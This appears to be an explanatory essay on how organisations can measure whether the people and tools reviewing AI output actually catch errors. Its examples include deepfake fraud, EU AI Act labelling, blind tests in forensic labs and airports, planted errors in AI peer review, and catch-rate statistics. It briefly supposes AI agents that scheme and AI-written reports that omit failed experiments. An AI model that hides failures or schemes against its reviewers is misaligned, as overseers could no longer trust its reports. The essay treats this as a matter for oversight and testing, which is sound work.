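Checking a request through a second channel works only if the person checking chooses that channel. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong suspected fraud after receiving a message about a secret payment. A video call with what looked like senior colleagues removed the suspicion, and the employee paid out about $25 million. The fraudsters had supplied this second channel, and the colleagues on the call were fakes.

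Ringing back proves that whoever answers controls the customer's phone number. That person is usually the customer, but a criminal can gain control by persuading the phone company to transfer the number or by stealing the phone. Google reported in 2019 that a similar check for online accounts, sending a code to the owner's phone by text message, blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. A prompt on the owner's device, which a criminal can't intercept by taking over the number, blocked 99% of the bulk attacks and 90% of the targeted ones. These figures are for logins, and ringing back may be less effective because a person can be talked out of doing it.

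If nobody answers when the bank rings back, that isn't much evidence of fraud, because people are often busy. But the bank can hold the payment until it gets confirmation. Ringing back is therefore safer than looking for a watermark, because someone who finds no watermark may be reassured when they should be suspicious.

### What European law requires

The EU has made some of these records compulsory. Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026 (Daws, 2026, *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*). Generative AI providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, must label them for people. The law also requires that users know when they are dealing with a chatbot. An organisation doesn't have to label the text if a person has reviewed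 it and someone takes editorial responsibility, so in that case the law relies on human inspection instead of a label.

A later regulation gave generative systems on the market before 2 August another four months to start marking their output. That period ended on 2 December 2026. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

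On 10 June, the European Commission published a voluntary code with practical steps for meeting these duties (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Independent experts drew it up, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The law firm Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Some companies have already explained their plans, including Anthropic, which set out in August how it would mark text from its Claude models, according to Uuk's *The Watermarking Era* (2026).

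Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that a provider can fully meet the requirement for machine-readable marking while someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark, because most people have no access to the detectors. This is a fair criticism of the marking duty, and the separate duty to label deepfakes won't help if the person who shares one ignores the law.

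The rules should still increase the share of ordinary AI content that carries a mark, so that platforms and newsrooms with detectors can sort it better. They will do less to prevent fraud, so a bank should treat an unmarked voice in December 2026 much as it did in July.

### What a judge still has to decide

None of these records shows whether the content is right. If a real doctor misreads a chart and records a message prescribing a dangerous dose, the file can have a valid signature and no watermark, and the surgery can confirm by phone that the doctor sent it.

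Proof checkers such as Lean can verify correctness, but only for claims that someone can state formally. Nobody has a formal definition of a fair summary or of good evidence that an AI agent isn't scheming. Lean can confirm a theorem about a simplified agent, but people still have to decide whether real agents are similar enough for the theorem to apply.

Larger judgements often contain smaller questions that software can answer. Before an expert reads an AI-written research report, software can confirm that the cited papers exist, that each quotation appears in its source and that the code reproduces the reported numbers. This would leave the expert more time for questions that software can't answer. But a report can pass all these checks and still omit a failed experiment.

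## How can overseers find out that their judges are failing, and what should they change?

A reviewer who approves a research report that is missing an experiment rarely hears about it again, and the approval looks just like a correct one. An organisation can work this way for years with no sign that many of its verdicts are wrong.

Reviewers' confidence doesn't reveal that they are failing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people who knew Python wrote small programs with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a planted defect but passed the automatic checks, which the instructions said covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of these 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

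A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 planted defects when the agent's code had visibly failed in the previous task, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is rough because it comes from only six people.

Checking whether reviewers agree isn't a reliable way to detect failure either, because they may all rely on the same misleading cue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a lawyer's filing cited cases that didn't exist. The trial court relied on those cases in its order, which an appeal court later overturned. The lawyer and the trial court both accepted the citations, presumably because they looked real.

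To find out how often judges fail, an overseer has to give them cases with known answers. The most realistic way is to mix these "seeded cases" into the judges' ordinary work without telling them.

### Hidden tests in a crime laboratory

Accredited forensic laboratories must take regular proficiency tests, but analysts usually know when they are being tested. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that in a 1977 comparison, laboratories made more errors on samples disguised as ordinary work than on declared tests.

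Hundl and colleagues describe how the Houston Forensic Science Center began secretly testing its analysts in 2015. A separate quality team prepares fake cases, such as blood with a known alcohol level or bullets from a known gun. Volunteers leave fingerprints that the team has registered under false names, and police officers let the team put their names on the requests. By 2018 the team aimed for fake cases to equal about 5% of each section's workload.

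Analysts completed 901 of these cases by the end of 2018, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests. Some forms had suspiciously neat handwriting, so the quality team began writing with their non-dominant hands. Another giveaway was a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. Analysts who spot a test get a gift card and explain what gave it away, and those who guess wrong pay a dollar.

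The perfect record is stronger evidence for some laboratory sections than for others. Excluding tests that analysts recognised, the toxicology section completed 368 cases without an error, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.8%. The firearms section completed only 22, which is compatible with a rate of up to 13%. The researchers also work for the laboratory they assessed.

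The standard for "satisfactory" was also lenient. In one drugs case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint processing, so the laboratory added a third check. Testing only the analyst's chemistry would not have revealed this failure.

The firearms results show how much a pass can hide. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report that examiners never wrongly declared a match or ruled one out in 51 fake cases. But they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite answer, or 43%. (The paper's figure of 40.3% also counts 29 items that were unfit for comparison.)

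| True answer | Comparisons | "Inconclusive" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 31% |
| Different guns | 143 | 74% |

The laboratory had deliberately chosen difficult items, and "inconclusive" was often the sensible answer. But "inconclusive" answers never counted as errors, so overseers also need to know how often a judge gives a useful answer.

### Weapons that were never in the bag

Many airports test their security screeners with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners soon learn whether they caught it. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many of these pictures to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

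*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the threat images inserted into their X-rays. The researchers then asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images, a sample that included extra images screeners had missed. After correcting for this, they estimated that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. The figure was 65% for weapons added to loose items in a tray but 8% for those added to bags. In some images, the weapon appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Screeners who learn to notice such flaws could score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

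Undercover tests in the United States produced much worse results. In 2017 ABC News asked a source familiar with a classified report whether screeners had failed 80% of the tests, and the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." This figure is only loosely comparable with the 88%, because the tests took place in different countries and the undercover tests also assessed equipment and procedures. Even so, a high score on projected images is weak evidence that screeners would catch someone trying to get a weapon past them.

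Hidden tests are also useless if nobody collects the results. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found in 2016 that some airports had not reported test data as required. The airport security agency had also decided that pass rates from one of its undercover programmes were unreliable.

### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and other researchers in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs found that players of a phone game about airport screening were very poor at detecting the rarest items across millions of trials.

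If the same applies to AI review, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as AI systems improve. At Wolfe's rates, they would miss 35 of the 500 errors in a thousand outputs from a poor system, and 3 of the 10 errors in a thousand outputs from a good one. The good system is still much safer, but a test in which half the outputs were faulty would suggest that reviewers miss 7% of errors, when they would miss 30% of the good system's. This research used visual searches, so its rates may not apply to reading code or arguments.

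It is also hard to get people to notice rare errors. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and the only one that increased detection was adding short periods when targets were frequent and people got feedback. This also increased false alarms. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to wandering attention, which would explain why telling people to be careful helps so little.

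Seeded cases may help. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls. Mixing 50 extra displays that contained a T and came with feedback into 250 ordinary ones helped students find more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays, without more false alarms. But when there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. Eye tracking showed that people looked at no more items than before, but looked more at those resembling the frequent target.

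Reviewers who often see planted arithmetic errors may get better at finding them but no better at finding missing evidence, so overseers should vary the kinds of errors they plant.

Seeding errors also changes the reviewer performance it is meant to measure. If 5 of 1,000 real outputs are faulty and an overseer adds 50 seeded errors, reviewers will encounter errors about ten times as often. This will probably make them more alert, so an organisation that stops seeding after a good result can't assume that its reviewers will keep performing as well.

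### What the judge should know first

A judge who has already heard the supposed answer may see the evidence differently. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

AI suggestions can have a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually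 often, so these figures don't show how often real systems mislead doctors.

Some forensic laboratories limit such effects with linear sequential unmasking, which controls the order in which an examiner receives information. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a handwriting expert studies the questioned document before seeing the suspect's writing. As *Biased and Biasing* explains, the FBI moved towards this approach after it wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, in 2004. An official inquiry had found circular reasoning in that case, which can happen when examiners look for features of a suspect's print in an unclear one.

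In AI review, this would mean first giving the reviewer the task, the output and any source material needed to check it. After recording a verdict, the reviewer would see an instrument's finding, then the AI system's own explanation, and finally colleagues' verdicts. The reviewer could change the verdict at each step, but the organisation would keep every version.

This won't remove all bias, as Recchia and colleagues' experiments showed. But if the organisation recorded each verdict and used seeded cases, it would see which information helped reviewers and which did harm, and could stop showing them anything that usually made their judgements worse.

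### Building seeded cases for AI review

Researchers have begun to test AI reviewers by planting errors in scientific papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) began with obvious mistakes, which the models found easily. To make the test harder, Litvak also deleted important information, such as how a study had calculated its main result. The final test had 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions.

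Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a reviewer could have done well by criticizing everything. The test also relied on an AI model to match comments to planted errors, with only some checks by hand.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) offers a better design to copy. The researchers made four versions of each of 30 papers, one unaltered to measure false alarms and three with a few planted errors each. The 357 errors ranged from subtle to blatant and involved mathematics, numbers, citations and general matters such as contradictions.

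The researchers' own system scored highest in astrophysics, at 71%, and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions scored highest in machine learning, at 81%. In astrophysics, the researchers' system caught 80% of numerical errors but only 47% of citation errors. Two small models built for reviewing papers caught less than 3% of all errors, even in machine learning, the field they had been trained on, so a model's ability to write text in the form of a review is no evidence that it can find mistakes.

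Reviewers also need the same time and tools in the test as in ordinary work. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked business briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure. It caught none of the errors when it couldn't look anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. A test with nine lookups would be a poor measure of a reviewer who normally has time for one.

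An organisation could build its own tests by taking sound outputs and planting errors similar to ones that have already caused trouble. A second expert should confirm that each error is real and serious enough to matter. The altered output should match the original in length and style so that reviewers can't recognise it as a test. Different reviewers should get the original and altered versions, because anyone who saw both could find the error by comparing them.

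Somebody also has to intercept the seeded case after the verdict. The Houston team presented its fake fingerprint cases as burglaries and other non-violent crimes because examiners search and register prints from those crimes only in a local database, which kept the fake evidence out of the state and national databases. An AI developer must make sure that a planted bug never reaches customers and that verdicts on seeded cases don't end up in training data by accident.

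Overseers can't test judges with planted errors that nobody knows how to make. An expert who can't tell a subtly flawed safety argument from a sound one can't produce a reliable pair for testing others. Overseers can partly fill this gap by testing judges on old outputs whose flaws emerged later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record the defects they find after review and how long each took to discover. But these records won't include flaws that nobody ever discovers, and reviewers who catch every planted error may still miss all such flaws.

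### What the numbers can show

Suppose reviewers catch 120 of 200 seeded errors. The estimated catch rate is 60%, and the usual 95% range is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 0.60 ± 0.07

or 53% to 67%. This range covers only the luck of which cases happened to be in the test. It doesn't cover the possibility that planted errors are easier to find than natural ones.

The average can also hide a serious weakness:

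| Planted error | Caught | Catch rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 45 of 50 | 90% | 79–96% |
| Misquoted source | 40 of 50 | 80% | 67–89% |
| Faulty method | 30 of 50 | 60% | 46–72% |
| Missing evidence | 5 of 50 | 10% | 4–21% |
| All | 120 of 200 | 60% | 53–67% |

(The figures are illustrative.)

The 60% average is badly misleading if missing evidence is the error that could do the most harm. Testing judges on more arithmetic would raise the average without making anyone safer.

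A perfect score also leaves the miss rate uncertain. If reviewers miss a share m of errors, the chance that they catch all of 60 errors is (1 − m)⁶⁰, which is 5% when m is about 4.9%. A perfect score on 60 errors therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 5%. To lower that limit to 1%, reviewers would have to catch about 300 errors without a miss.

How reviewers judge sound outputs matters as much as how they judge faulty ones. Suppose 2% of outputs are faulty, and reviewers catch 60% of the faulty ones but wrongly flag 10% of the sound ones. Of 10,000 outputs, they would pass 80 of the 200 faulty ones and 8,820 of the 9,800 sound ones. About 0.9% of the passed outputs would be faulty, down from 2% before review, but reviewers would also raise 980 false alarms.

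The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many natural errors reviewers missed. If they found 12 natural errors last month and catch 60% of errors like them, there were probably about 20, and reviewers missed about 8 of them. Litvak suggests a similar correction for estimating how common each kind of error is, but points out that it fails for errors that nobody catches.

### From test results to a procedure

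An organisation can use these measurements to decide who or what should check each kind of output. It should first state exactly what the judge has to find out. For example, it could replace "Is this summary good?", which is too vague to test, with "Does this summary leave out a clause that would change the client's decision?" Hwang and colleagues found that overall preferences were a poor guide to particular aspects of a research report, and recommend asking experts about each aspect separately.

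The organisation should next measure how well reviewers do without help, using both seeded errors and sound cases. It should then test each aid alone and with the reviewers, since people using an aid often do worse than the aid does alone. Suppose every method wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs, and the results are as follows.

| Output | Reviewer alone | Instrument alone | Both together | Decision |
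|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine code | 60% | 90% | 80% | Let the instrument decide |
| Contract summaries | 70% | 65% | 85% | Use both |
| Safety arguments for a new model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Hold back |

(The figures are illustrative shares of seeded errors caught.)

These tests need enough cases to tell the methods apart. With 50 errors per method, the gap between 70% and 85% could still be luck, but with 200 it would be clear. The organisation should repeat the tests whenever the AI system, the instrument or the kind of work changes.

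Reviewers should also be able to answer "cannot tell". Suppose reviewers pass 30 of 100 faulty summaries when forced to choose. With the extra option, they might pass only 12 and send the other 18 for a slower check, along with 90 of 900 sound ones. The organisation would do six extra checks for each faulty summary that would otherwise have passed, which is worthwhile for contracts but perhaps not for restaurant recommendations.

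"Cannot tell" must never count as a pass, or reviewers could use it to approve anything difficult. Seeded cases also show who overuses it on cases that colleagues can decide. As with fingerprints, a "cannot tell" can be evidence about the correct answer. The Houston examiners answered "inconclusive" about 2.4 times as often when the guns were different as when they were the same.

If every method fails, or nobody can build a convincing test, the organisation should hold the output back. This is the hardest step to accept, because the output may well be good and a competitor may release something similar. The organisation could still use the output where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, or ask the AI system to redo the work in a form that someone can check. Asking another reviewer to approve the original output would only make the risk harder to see.

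### Costs and objections

Materials for hidden tests can be cheap. In 2018 the Houston laboratory spent less than $400 on test supplies for each section except toxicology, where it spent $28,901. Labour costs more, and Hundl and colleagues recommend at least two full-time staff. For an AI developer, 200 half-hour cases would take reviewers 100 hours and cost about $3,100 at the rate Hwang and colleagues paid their experts. Building realistic cases could easily cost more.

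Reviewers may also feel that their employer is trying to trap them. Houston's analysts know the programme exists, and the laboratory has used the results to improve its procedures. This seems wiser than judging individuals by each result. Someone who catches 6 of 10 seeded errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. If people's jobs depend on such small samples, they will have a strong reason to try to spot the tests instead of looking for errors.

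Someone also has to remain responsible for important decisions, however well an instrument performs. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that overseers can understand a system's limits, notice when something goes wrong and interpret the output correctly. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system.

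Article 14 doesn't itself require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. A reviewer who can stop the system but misses 90% of dangerous errors has the authority the article describes without the ability to use it well. Seeded cases would help providers and the organisations using their systems show that oversight works in practice. They would also protect reviewers from blame for errors their employer knew they couldn't see.

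Article 14 generally requires two competent people to separately confirm any match made by a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features before anyone acts on it. If each person would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 4%. If both mistook the same lookalikes for matches, the figure could be as high as 20%. An organisation could find out which figure is closer to the truth by mixing known false matches into the cases the two people check.
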